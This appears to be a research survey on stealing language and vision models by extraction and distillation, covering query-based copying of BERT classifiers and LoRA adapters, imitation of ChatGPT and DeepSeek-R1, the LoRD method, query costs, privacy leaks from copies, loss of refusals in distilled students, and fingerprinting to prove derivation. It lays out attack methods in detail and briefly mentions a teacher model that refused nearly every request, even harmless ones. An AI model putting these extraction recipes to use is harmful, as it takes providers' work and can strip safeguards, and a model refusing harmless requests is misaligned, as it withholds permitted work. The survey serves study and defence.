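A stronger base model helped an attacker more than one that matched the victim's. An attacker who chose a 12-layer model because the victim had 12 layers would have got a worse copy than one who took the larger model. Krishna and colleagues also copied BERT-large with XLNet-large, a stronger model of a different design. On SQuAD, the XLNet copy scored 89.2 and the BERT copy 86.1, although both learned from BERT's answers. The researchers called matching the architecture "a secondary concern".

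Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, varied the original instead. They used 12-layer BERT to copy six classifiers of customer reviews, built on BERT, XLNet or RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT). The copy of the 12-layer BERT classifier, whose base matched, was the least accurate of the six, at 85.2%, and the copy of a 12-layer XLNet was the most accurate, at 86.1%. But the 12-layer BERT classifier was also the least accurate original, and its copy kept 99.6% of the original's accuracy, compared with 98.3% to 99.1% for the other five. Here too, matching the base had an effect of about one point.

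### Adapters on a public base

The largest measured advantage comes from image classifiers. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) attacked five models, each made of a public vision model and a LoRA adapter. The attacker knew the class names, such as bird species. He used a language model to write descriptions of varied scenes for each class, and a public image generator to turn the descriptions into pictures. He started training his own adapter on these pictures, with the class names as labels. He then queried the target model, up to 10,000 times in all, only on new pictures where his copy was unsure or disagreed with the intended label.

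Wang and colleagues ran the attack twice, once with the victim's own base model and once with a different one. They also tried an older method, Knockoff Nets, which queries the victim with ordinary pictures from the web. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Pictures | Original | StolenLoRA, same base | StolenLoRA, different base | Knockoff Nets, same base | Knockoff Nets, different base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
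| Birds | 88.1 | 73.2 | 50.1 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| Objects | 94.5 | 89.3 | 65.0 | 85.7 | 41.3 |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5 | 82.6 | 65.1 | 79.2 | 41.8 |
| Food | 91.1 | 80.6 | 44.5 | 82.5 | 14.5 |
| Flowers | 98.7 | 87.5 | 61.2 | 76.2 | 14.2 |

StolenLoRA's accuracy was 18 to 36 points higher when it used the same base model as the original. With the same base, the older method came within 11 points of StolenLoRA and beat it on food, so the choice of base mattered more than the choice of attack. The paper's abstract suggests that copies reached 96.6% of the original's accuracy even with a different base, but its results show that figure only for the same base. The best copy with a different base reached 76.1%.

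The gap combines the effect of matching the victim's base with any difference in how well the two bases suit these tasks. The victim's base was trained on ImageNet-21k, a very large picture collection. The alternative base was trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k, by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and may have been a worse starting point. Wang and colleagues didn't run the reverse experiment, with a victim built on the alternative base, which would have separated the two effects as the BERT pairings do.

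They also proposed a defence. The provider trains two adapters, A and B, to be accurate but to give different probabilities, by minimising

loss(A) + loss(B) − λ KL(A‖B)

where KL measures the difference between their outputs and λ sets how much that difference counts. The service then picks one of the two at random for each query, so the thief trains on inconsistent answers. On the birds, with the same base, the defence cut the accuracy of Knockoff Nets from 71% to 21%. StolenLoRA lost only about 10 points, because it chooses its queries carefully and corrects its labels during training. Honest customers would also get less consistent probabilities.

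*When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies adapted language models whose base the attacker already knows exactly. The attacker sends the same text to the service and to his own copy of the base, then subtracts one set of logits from the other. The difference is the effect of the private adaptation. From these differences, a classifier correctly identified the type of adaptation for 8 of 12 BERT services, where guessing would get 3. When the service returned only labels, the classifier did no better than chance.

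Knowing the kind of adaptation didn't reduce the number of queries needed to copy the model. An attacker who first spent queries identifying it needed 200 queries to produce a copy that agreed with the original 80% of the time, while one who went straight to ordinary distillation needed 100. With the largest query budget, agreement was 81.1% for the first attacker and 79.1% for the second. In another comparison, the adapter trained on the inferred structure scored 35.6% on MNLI, where guessing among three answers gives 33%. Distilling a full model first and then converting it to an adapter gave 51.7%, but took about 4.5 times as much training.

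The same differences in logits were better at recognising a private adapter. They distinguished services running the same adapter from services running independently trained adapters of the same type with an AUC of 0.94, but the final test included only five services.

Some services use encryption or split processing to fine-tune a hidden model on a customer's private data, and this can show the customer more than an ordinary API does. *VeilTune* (2026) describes an attack on three such systems. In this attack, the customer records the logits or internal vectors revealed at each training step and fits a copy of the adapter to them.

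### Traits that pass through unrelated data

There is a theoretical reason to expect a matching base to help. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model to love cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal, although its training data contained no mention of cats.

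Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theorem that Cloud and colleagues offered as an explanation. Under suitable conditions, a student that starts from the teacher's own initial weights, and trains on the teacher's outputs, moves in a direction aligned with the teacher's change. A simplified version shows why. Suppose fine-tuning changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. Its output for a prompt x then shifts by about J(x)Δ_T, where J(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output. One training step that reduces the squared gap between student and teacher changes the student's weights by

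Δ_S = η Σ_x J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ_T

and therefore

Δ_T · Δ_S = η Σ_x |J(x)Δ_T|² ≥ 0

The sum can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about. Suppose a model has two weights, and the second mostly controls its taste in animals. The teacher's weights changed by (1, 2). The output on a prompt about numbers depends on the two weights with strengths 1 and 0.5, so the teacher's output shifts by 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 2 × (1, 0.5) = (0.2, 0.1). The second weight has moved towards the teacher's, although the prompt had nothing to do with animals. With other numbers, a single weight could move away from the teacher's, because the result covers only the direction of the whole change. The result also doesn't determine how far the student moves.

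If the student starts from another base, the gap between the two models' outputs is no longer J(x)Δ_T. It mostly reflects the difference between the bases, and the argument fails. This doesn't prove that transfer between different bases is impossible, and the experiments disagree about whether it happens:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences through numbers between OLMo and Qwen, in either direction.
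- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a weak effect. After training on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen model, a student built on the same model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few per cent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.
- Tang and colleagues found transfer between every kind of pair they tried, though it was far stronger within one model.

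Tang and colleagues used small open models, mostly the 160-million-parameter Pythia. They counted the runs in which a student's preference for the chosen animal was stronger than every control student's.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random weights before pre-training, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 points |
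| Different random weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different random weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The advantage of a shared base disappeared when students trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated. In 13 of 30 pairings of different models, a teacher with another base passed on more of its preference than a teacher with the student's own base did. A thief who receives only text from an API can't train a student this way.

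An ability might be worth stealing, unlike a preference for cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then collected its answers to unrelated instructions. A student built on the same Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far less accurate than its teacher. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family didn't improve, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for a control.

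The thief would normally ask about the task he wants to copy, and a student model with any base can then learn from the meaning of the answers. Tang and colleagues cite two other teams who report that preferences can also pass between model families when the training data are ordinary prose. A shared base might help most with behaviour the thief never thought to ask about, such as how the company's model responds to a customer who threatens to sue.

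### Is finding the base a first step of theft?

The BERT results give a rough estimate of how many queries a thief could save by matching the base model. On both MNLI and SQuAD, doubling the queries from half the size of the original training set to its full size raised the copy's score by about two points, roughly as much as matching the base did. At the estimated prices, a thief who knew the base could save about $190 on MNLI or $60 on SQuAD.

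Finding the base could take far fewer queries than that. The winner of the 2022 attribution contest made 1,212 calls to investigate twelve models, compared with about 196,000 for half of the MNLI queries. Finding the base first would therefore save queries overall if the answer was right and no stronger base was available. The XLNet copy gained three points on SQuAD without any investigation of the base.

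A thief who doesn't know the victim's base model can store the API's answers, fine-tune several public models on some of them, and keep the model that agrees best with the rest. This takes more computing but no more queries. The chosen model may not be the victim's base, since a stronger model can agree with the answers better, as XLNet did.

None of these studies identifies an unknown base model from its answers and then compares a copy made with that knowledge to one made without it. They also don't compare matched and mismatched copies of a fine-tuned chat model that writes complete replies. The size of the advantage is therefore unknown for the customer-service company's text-only API. It could be close to the one or two points found with BERT or to the much larger gap found with vision adapters.

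### What a copy can expose about the training data

An attacker who copies a model can read the copy's internal vectors. Chen and colleagues tested whether these vectors reveal private facts about the people in the victim's training data. After copying the classifier, the attacker takes some texts for which he knows a private attribute, such as the author's gender. He runs them through the copy and trains a small network to predict the attribute from the copy's vectors. He then applies that network to texts from the victim's training data.

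He, Chen and colleagues (2022) extended the work to more defences in *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* The two studies share three authors and many of their results, so the second doesn't confirm the first independently. The table shows the attacker's scores with as many queries as the victim had training examples. The score for names is F1, and the others are accuracies.

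| Training data | Attribute | Always guessing the commonest value | BERT before fine-tuning | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Which of five people an article names | 50.1 | 30.6 | 84.2 |
| Blog posts | Author's age group and gender | 50.4% | 56.0% | 65.7% |
| US customer reviews | Author's age group and gender | 61.9% | 50.6% | 64.0% |

The names leaked clearly, but on the customer reviews the attacker did only two points better than if it had always guessed the most common value. This advantage was even smaller when the victim and the copy had different base models.

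It is less certain that the leak comes from the victim's private data. One copy of the blog classifier, made with few and unsuitable queries, put only 18% of blog posts under the right topic but revealed age and gender almost as well as the good copies did. The attacker also needs the rest of each person's text to infer the missing attribute. Fine-tuning on almost any text of this kind might make such attributes easier to read from BERT's vectors, and the two baselines in the table don't rule that out. A defence against copying also did not stop the leak. When the news service changed its probabilities to mislead copiers, the copy's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%, but the attacker still scored 82 on the names.

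Knowing the base helps more with another privacy attack, membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. The attacker compares the probabilities that the victim model and a reference model assign to the text, so he needs log-probabilities for text of his choice. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the best reference was a model the attacker had trained on data like the victim's. The next best was the victim's own base, followed by models of the same family and similar size. The choice of reference made little difference when the fine-tuning data were unlike the pre-training data, as support conversations might be.

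## How much ability does a copy trained on another model's text acquire?

A copied message sorter has to learn only one task, but a copied chat model would have to learn thousands, usually from text alone. For each prompt x and stored answer y, the copier adjusts the student's weights to minimise

−Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where q is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote at position t. Each token is a separate prediction to learn from, so an answer of 5,000 tokens provides far more training than a one-word answer to the same question.

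### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

By spring 2023, several groups had fine-tuned public models on ChatGPT's answers. The makers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested whether such copies were as good as they seemed. Without querying ChatGPT themselves, they gathered about 50,000 conversations that users had posted online, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They then trained GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of this text.

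About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the copies' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on exam questions, factual questions and programming problems, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse.

The copies had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, the copy with the most training data 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83% of the time. When asked about a machine-learning method, one copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

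Copying a narrow ability worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a public test. They then trained separate copies on those. ChatGPT scored 31 on the test.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Conversations on all subjects | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers like the test's | 22 | 27 |

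The narrow data closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. Training answers that contain facts the student never learned may even teach it to guess. In these experiments, a larger base model improved the scores much more than extra ChatGPT data did.

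The researchers concluded that a company with a powerful private base model is less vulnerable to copying than one that fine-tunes a public model on private data. If a company fine-tunes a public model for customer service, for example, a thief can download an equally good base model and needs to copy only how the company's model handles support.

Style is still easier to copy than accuracy. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained a student with under a billion parameters to summarise text. The student closed 92% of the gap with its teacher in summary length, but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source.

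### Copying worked reasoning

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first reasoning model, a type of model that writes out its working at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its own reasoning model, R1, gives the results of training smaller models on R1's working. DeepSeek owned R1, so it could see all the working and didn't have to pay for queries.

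DeepSeek assembled 804,745 samples, which averaged 5,355 tokens. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly in maths and programming. DeepSeek generated several answers to each problem and kept only correct ones with readable working. The other 200,000 samples covered tasks such as writing and translation. The company then fine-tuned six public models on the whole set. It did not use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for successful attempts.

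The table gives scores in per cent on a school maths contest (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | Maths | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student from Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
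| Student from Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student from Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

These students learned far more than style. The 32B student scored within 7 to 10 points of its teacher, which has about twenty times as many parameters. The gains were uneven. The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o at contest maths but did much worse in science and programming.

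DeepSeek also trained the same 32B base model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 25.6 points lower in maths than the student trained on R1's answers, and 7 to 17 points lower on the other two tests. Copying good reasoning therefore worked much better than having the smaller model discover it by trial and error. This comparison leaves out the reinforcement learning used to produce R1.

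Other researchers have used far fewer examples. *s1* (2025) selected 1,000 training examples from a pool of 59,000. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 37 worked examples. On 44 unfamiliar tasks, the teacher succeeded at 20, while the student succeeded at 9 in one run and 11 in another, about half as many. A set this small can't contain much new knowledge, so it probably teaches the student to make better use of abilities it already has.

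### Why the working helps

Suppose the customer-service company deducts $10 for shipping from every refund, then halves the rest if the customer returns the item after 30 days. A customer returns an $80 item after 40 days. If the API replies only "$35", a student could learn to deduct $45 from every price, which gives the wrong refund for any other price. A reply that includes "80 − 10 = 70" and "40 days is more than 30, so half of 70 is 35" rules out this mistake. It also divides the problem into steps that are each easy to predict. When the student writes such steps for a new customer, it can use each result in the next calculation instead of producing the final number at once.

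*The Distillation Game* (2026) compared training Llama 3.2 3B on three commercial models' final answers with training it on their working. It tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH, which is harder.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Working from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
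| Working from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Working from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Copies trained on answers with the working shown scored about 50 points higher on the easier problems than copies trained on final answers alone, but only 1 to 5 points higher on the harder ones. The untrained model scored close to zero, possibly in part because it did not present its answers in the expected form, so some of the improvement may be in formatting rather than mathematics.

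In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), students trained to carry out tasks on websites did best when they learned from the teacher's complete reasoning, and did worse with shortened reasoning than with none. A student trained on the full reasoning succeeded at 41.5% of the tasks, compared with 33.6% for one trained on the actions alone. Cutting each passage of reasoning to 500 characters lowered the rate to 31.0%, and cutting it to 250 lowered it to 26.8%, probably because the cuts taught the student to stop mid-thought. This matters to copiers because some providers hide or shorten their models' reasoning.

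### What limits the student

DeepSeek trained all six of its students on the same samples, but their maths scores ranged from 28.9% to 72.6%, so a student's base model makes a large difference. It also affects how much reasoning the student can use. *Interaction Scaling* varied the length of the teacher's reasoning in the training data and tested the results on 18 hard tasks. The success rate was highest, at 44%, with a limit of 1,500 characters, compared with 17% at 3,000 characters and 6% with no reasoning. With so few tasks, the exact limit is unreliable, but longer reasoning clearly didn't always help.

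Reasoning also helps less with factual knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models on 1,000 factual questions and found that longer reasoning didn't consistently make them more accurate and sometimes led to more false answers. This is only indirect evidence about copies, but it suggests the 2023 finding on facts still applies to students that learn to reason.

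A copy's ability also depends on how varied its training data is. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter student on school maths alone, and its scores on other tests fell below those of its base model, even with a stronger teacher. Adding a broader dataset, one tenth the size, raised the student above its base on all five tests. In this kind of distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct them. A copier with a text-only API couldn't use this procedure but would still need varied prompts.

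Copiers often keep only the teacher's correct answers, as DeepSeek did, so problems the teacher fails never enter the training set. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) concludes that no later training algorithm can make up for their absence. That seems too strong for maths and programming, where a copier can check answers automatically and could train the student on the missing problems by trial and error.

Reasoning that ends in a correct answer isn't always useful for training. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites an experiment in which models saw the right answer and then wrote reasoning to justify it. Training on such reasoning could make student models worse.

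The best-performing model isn't always the best one to copy:

- *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared several teachers. Students of QwQ-32B did 1.9% better in programming and 2.6% better in maths than students of DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher than QwQ-32B on average.
- *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found that GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest model on its tests and the weakest teacher.
- *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that teachers from distant model families often gave worse results, perhaps because their way of reasoning was unfamiliar to the student.

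However, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared two teachers from one family, and the larger was at least as good on four of five tasks. A copier would do best to test a small sample from each available teacher before buying a large set of answers.

### LoRD: learning from the copy's own attempts

In the last stage of training a chat model, developers usually show it pairs of answers and raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A copier who trains only on the finished model's answers never sees the rejected ones. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to make up for the missing rejected answers in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*.

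In their method, LoRD, the copy writes two answers of its own to each prompt. The attacker then checks how training towards the victim's answer has changed the probability of each. Suppose the copy's two answers about refunds are "Nine days" and "Please call us". The first answer's log-probability rises from −4.0 to −3.0, while the second's falls from −3.5 to −3.7. LoRD treats "Nine days" as the better answer y⁺ and "Please call us" as the worse one y⁻, without asking the victim to judge either. It then minimises

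−log [P(y⁺) / P(y⁻)] − clip(log [P(y_v) / P(y⁻)])

where P is the copy's probability and y_v is the victim's answer. The first term teaches the preference, and the second keeps the copy close to the victim. The clip function limits how much the second term can count. If neither of the copy's answers passes a set threshold, the victim's answer takes the place of y⁺.

Liang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to copy GPT-3.5 Turbo. All scores in the table are out of 100. The translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation, and the others are accuracies.

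| Task | Queries | Victim | Copy before training | Plain imitation | LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 16 | 31.3 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| German to English | 16 | 37.7 | 13.0 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Finnish to English | 16 | 25.2 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 64 | 82.8 | 62.2 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 64 | 41.4 | 39.1 | 38.1 | 40.8 |

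Plain imitation produced most of the improvement on the first four tasks, and LoRD added 0.4 to 2.5 points. On TruthfulQA, plain imitation's results varied too much between runs to show a difference. The two methods did equally well on summarisation. Sixteen examples are too few to teach a model Finnish, so much of the gain probably came from learning what kind of answer the test required.

Liang and colleagues argue that LoRD needs fewer queries because the copy explores alternative answers itself instead of collecting them from the victim. They prove that, under ideal conditions and with enough data, LoRD and plain imitation reach the same result. With LoRD, the copy also trains partly on its own wording, so it should pick up less of any watermark in the victim's text. The experiments didn't include long reasoning.

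### What a million answers cost

Suppose an API has a list price of $20 per million output tokens, and a copier buys one million answers of 5,000 tokens each:

1,000,000 × 5,000 = 5 billion tokens

5,000 million tokens × $20 per million = $100,000

At that price, a set the size of DeepSeek's would cost about $86,000. A set of 1,000 answers would cost $100.

The $100,000 doesn't include the prompts, which the copier has to write or collect and then pay for as input tokens. It is also enough only if he keeps every answer. If only half the answers are correct, he has to buy two million to get a million correct ones.

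It also leaves out the cost of training the student. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so three passes over the 5 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter student would take about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need 2,000 hours, or $4,000 at the $2 an hour that *DeepSeek-R1* assumes. Failed runs, testing, staff and any later reinforcement learning would add to this. The largest omitted cost is pre-training the student's base model, which a copier avoids by starting from a public one.

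DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 from its existing base model at $294,000 in rented processor time, including $10,000 for creating the training samples. Buying answers at this list price would therefore save less on processor time than one might expect. It would also save the copier the cost of researching a working method, which neither figure includes.

### Do copies lack the teacher's safeguards?

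Some announcements about unauthorised copying claim that the copies lack safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude, and The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards". That could describe a side effect of copying, but a White House memo in April 2026 alleged intent. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, the memo warned that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols". Defense One (2026) reported that the memo also said the copies don't match the original's full performance, which agrees with the experiments.

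A copy can't acquire safeguards that exist outside the original model's weights, such as a provider's filters on questions and answers or its suspension of suspicious accounts. DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and considerably higher when a separate risk-control system was running. People who copy R1 don't get that system, nor do people who legally download its weights.

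Refusals can pass to a copy because they are part of the teacher's text. Gudibande and colleagues found that as their copies trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, they wrote less toxic text and learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. Liang and colleagues trained copies on GPT-3.5's answers to prompts from a safety dataset. The average toxicity score fell from 7.9 to 4.9 with plain imitation and to 3.6 with LoRD, though LoRD didn't reduce profanity. *SafeSteer* (2026) deliberately transferred safety behaviour from a teacher that refused nearly every request, even harmless ones, and the students didn't start refusing harmless requests.

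Other experiments support the claim. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) took students that already refused harmful requests and trained them on a teacher's answers to harmless ones. The students became more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tried to train students to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Jailbreaks succeeded against the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, only 3.1% of the time, but its students became less safe. The researchers hypothesize that the students magnified the teacher's few failures and lost some of the effect of their earlier safety training.

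*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave slightly more toxic answers (20.3% versus 17.7%) and about twice as many stereotyped ones (10.5% versus 4.9%). In one privacy test, they leaked private information less often (5.1% versus 22.4%).

These results suggest that the outcome depends largely on which prompts the copier chooses. If he collects only maths and programming answers, the student's training data will contain few refusals, and it may stop refusing some requests it used to refuse. If he includes harmful requests that the teacher declines, the student can learn to decline them too. A student trained on the same answers with the provider's permission would turn out the same. An unauthorised copier may have less reason to add safety training afterwards, but distillation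 experiments can't test what copiers choose to do.

Researchers could test Anthropic's claim by training a student on the kinds of prompts that the alleged copiers sent and measuring how often it refuses harmful requests. The claim would be weakened if the student refused about as often as its teacher, and supported if it refused less often than before its training. They would also need a second student, trained on the same amount of harmless text from another source. If both students' refusal rates fell equally, the cause would be fine-tuning in general, and copying would add no special danger.

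## Can an owner show that a suspect model was derived from its own?

Suppose a rival of the customer-service company launches a support agent that sounds suspiciously like the company's. A former employee may have taken the company's LoRA adapter to the rival, which then trained it a little further. In that case, the rival is running the company's weights. Or the rival may have opened a customer account, collected 50,000 replies and trained its own model on them, without using the company's weights.

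Stealing weights and collecting replies leave different evidence. If the company had trained a secret answer into its adapter, a stolen copy would probably still give it, but the ordinary support replies used to train a student model wouldn't contain it. If the company's software instead adds a watermark while choosing each word, a student can pick it up from the replies, but someone who steals only the weights doesn't get the software that adds it.

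Researchers don't always distinguish between modifying a model's weights and distilling the model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* uses a single definition of "derived" for both. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) treats finding a model's ancestor and finding its teacher as separate problems.

### Secret questions and answers

To insert a fingerprint, an owner fine-tunes its model on a few questions with unusual answers until the model gives those answers reliably. The owner keeps the questions secret and can later test the suspect model on them with only text access. For the fingerprint to work, unrelated models must not give these answers, and the owner's model must still give them after further fine-tuning.

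*UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds fingerprints from tokens that are in a model's vocabulary but hardly ever occur in its training data. The secret question is a string of 11 to 15 such tokens, and the answer is a string of five. Ordinary fine-tuning data almost never contain these tokens, so later training barely disturbs the link between question and answer. A fingerprinted Llama-2-7B-Chat still gave its secret answer after fine-tuning on each of four datasets, which included maths problems and conversations in many languages. It also gave the same answer to 5.6% of 500 random strings, so someone who suspected a fingerprint might find it by trial and error. A host could also refuse prompts that look like gibberish.

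Fingerprint questions in plain English are harder to filter out, but fine-tuning more easily erases the trained answers to them. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by choosing answers that are unusual but not absurd. Asked for the official language of Germany, for example, the fingerprinted model outputs "Deutsch" instead of "German". Their method ranks the possible next tokens by probability, skips the most likely ones that together make up 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. Because the model already gives such an answer some probability, training has to change the model less.

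They inserted 24,576 fingerprints of this kind into Llama-3.1-8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed, with little loss on standard benchmarks. To test whether the fingerprints survive further training, they fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. With 1,024 fingerprints, 77% survived, compared with 9% when they paired English questions with random answers and trained in the same way. With 8,192 fingerprints, over 60% survived. They didn't test survival with more than 8,192, so the results don't show how many of the full 24,576 would last.

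An owner wants many questions because each one it uses in a dispute becomes public, and other hosts can then block it. An owner that shares its weights with several partners can also give each partner's copy a different set of questions, so that it can tell which partner a leaked copy came from.

A larger number also makes chance matches less of a problem. If the owner inserts M fingerprints and claims a model that gives more than m of the secret answers, Nasery and colleagues put the false positive rate at no more than

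exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²)

when the method picks each answer from three options. The formula allows for an unrelated model that gives the secret answer a third of the time. Suppose the owner sets m at 60% of the fingerprints. With 10 fingerprints the limit is 24%, which is useless as proof. With 50 it is 0.08%, and with 100 it is less than one in a million. The real rate should be much lower, since the original model gave the chosen answers only 1.4% of the time on average.

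### Chain & Hash

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) use only ten questions in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*. A formula assigns each question an answer from a list of 256 short phrases, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". They train the model on these questions combined with many system prompts, so that it still gives the secret answer when its host has instructed it, for example, to talk like a pirate.

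The owner claims a model if it gets at least two of the ten answers right. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each answer right, which makes the false positive rate about 0.0045%.

They then fine-tuned the fingerprinted models further. The table shows how many times an owner would need to ask the ten questions for a 99% chance of getting two different answers right. Each range covers eight set-ups, one without a system prompt and seven with different system prompts.

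| Model and further training | Nonsense questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, general instructions | 1 to 2 | 1 to 270 |
| Llama-3-8B, general instructions, then medical conversations | 2 to 6 | 3 to 35 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, medical conversations | 1 to 25 | 1 to 2 |

The fingerprints survived in every set-up, though neither type of question was always better. But repeated rounds also give an unrelated model more chances to match. If its chance of a match were one in a thousand on every attempt, the false positive rate would rise to 2.4% after 25 rounds and 72% after 270. The measured chance was usually far lower, but an owner who needs many rounds should run just as many on unrelated models before accusing anybody.

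The method also works on LoRA adapters, where verification never took more than two rounds. That matters to the customer-service company, because the adapter may be the only part of its model that it owns.

### Questions found after release

Shao and colleagues point out that an owner can't insert a fingerprint into a model that other people have already downloaded. But the owner can still search for strange questions that the model happens to answer in a particular way. In *ProFLingo*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) start with a simple question, such as "Where does the sun rise?", and choose a wrong answer, such as "north". They then look for a string of 32 tokens that makes the model give that answer when the string is placed before the question.

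The search starts with random tokens. The owner has the weights, so it can calculate how replacing each token would affect the probability of "north". It tries the most promising replacements, keeps those that help, and repeats this for 256 rounds, which takes about an hour and a half per question on one processor. To keep the string from making every model output "north", the owner allows only fragments of words and excludes the word "north" itself. The string must also work with two different chat templates, because the owner won't know which one the suspect model uses.

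Jin and colleagues made 50 such questions for each of two public models and asked other models the same questions. The table gives the share of questions to which each model gave the chosen wrong answer.

| Models tested | Questions made for Llama-2-7B | Questions made for Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fine-tuned versions | 18% to 58% | 14% to 32% |
| Eight unrelated models | 0% to 4% | 0% to 4% |
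| Other models from the same developer | 6% and 10% | 70% |

Every fine-tuned model gave more of the 50 wrong answers than any unrelated model, but the lowest fine-tuned result was close to the highest unrelated one. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave nine, and the closest unrelated model gave two. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B themselves, the share of these wrong answers it gave fell from 96% to 62% after only 800 examples, then more slowly to a low of 24% over 240,000 examples.

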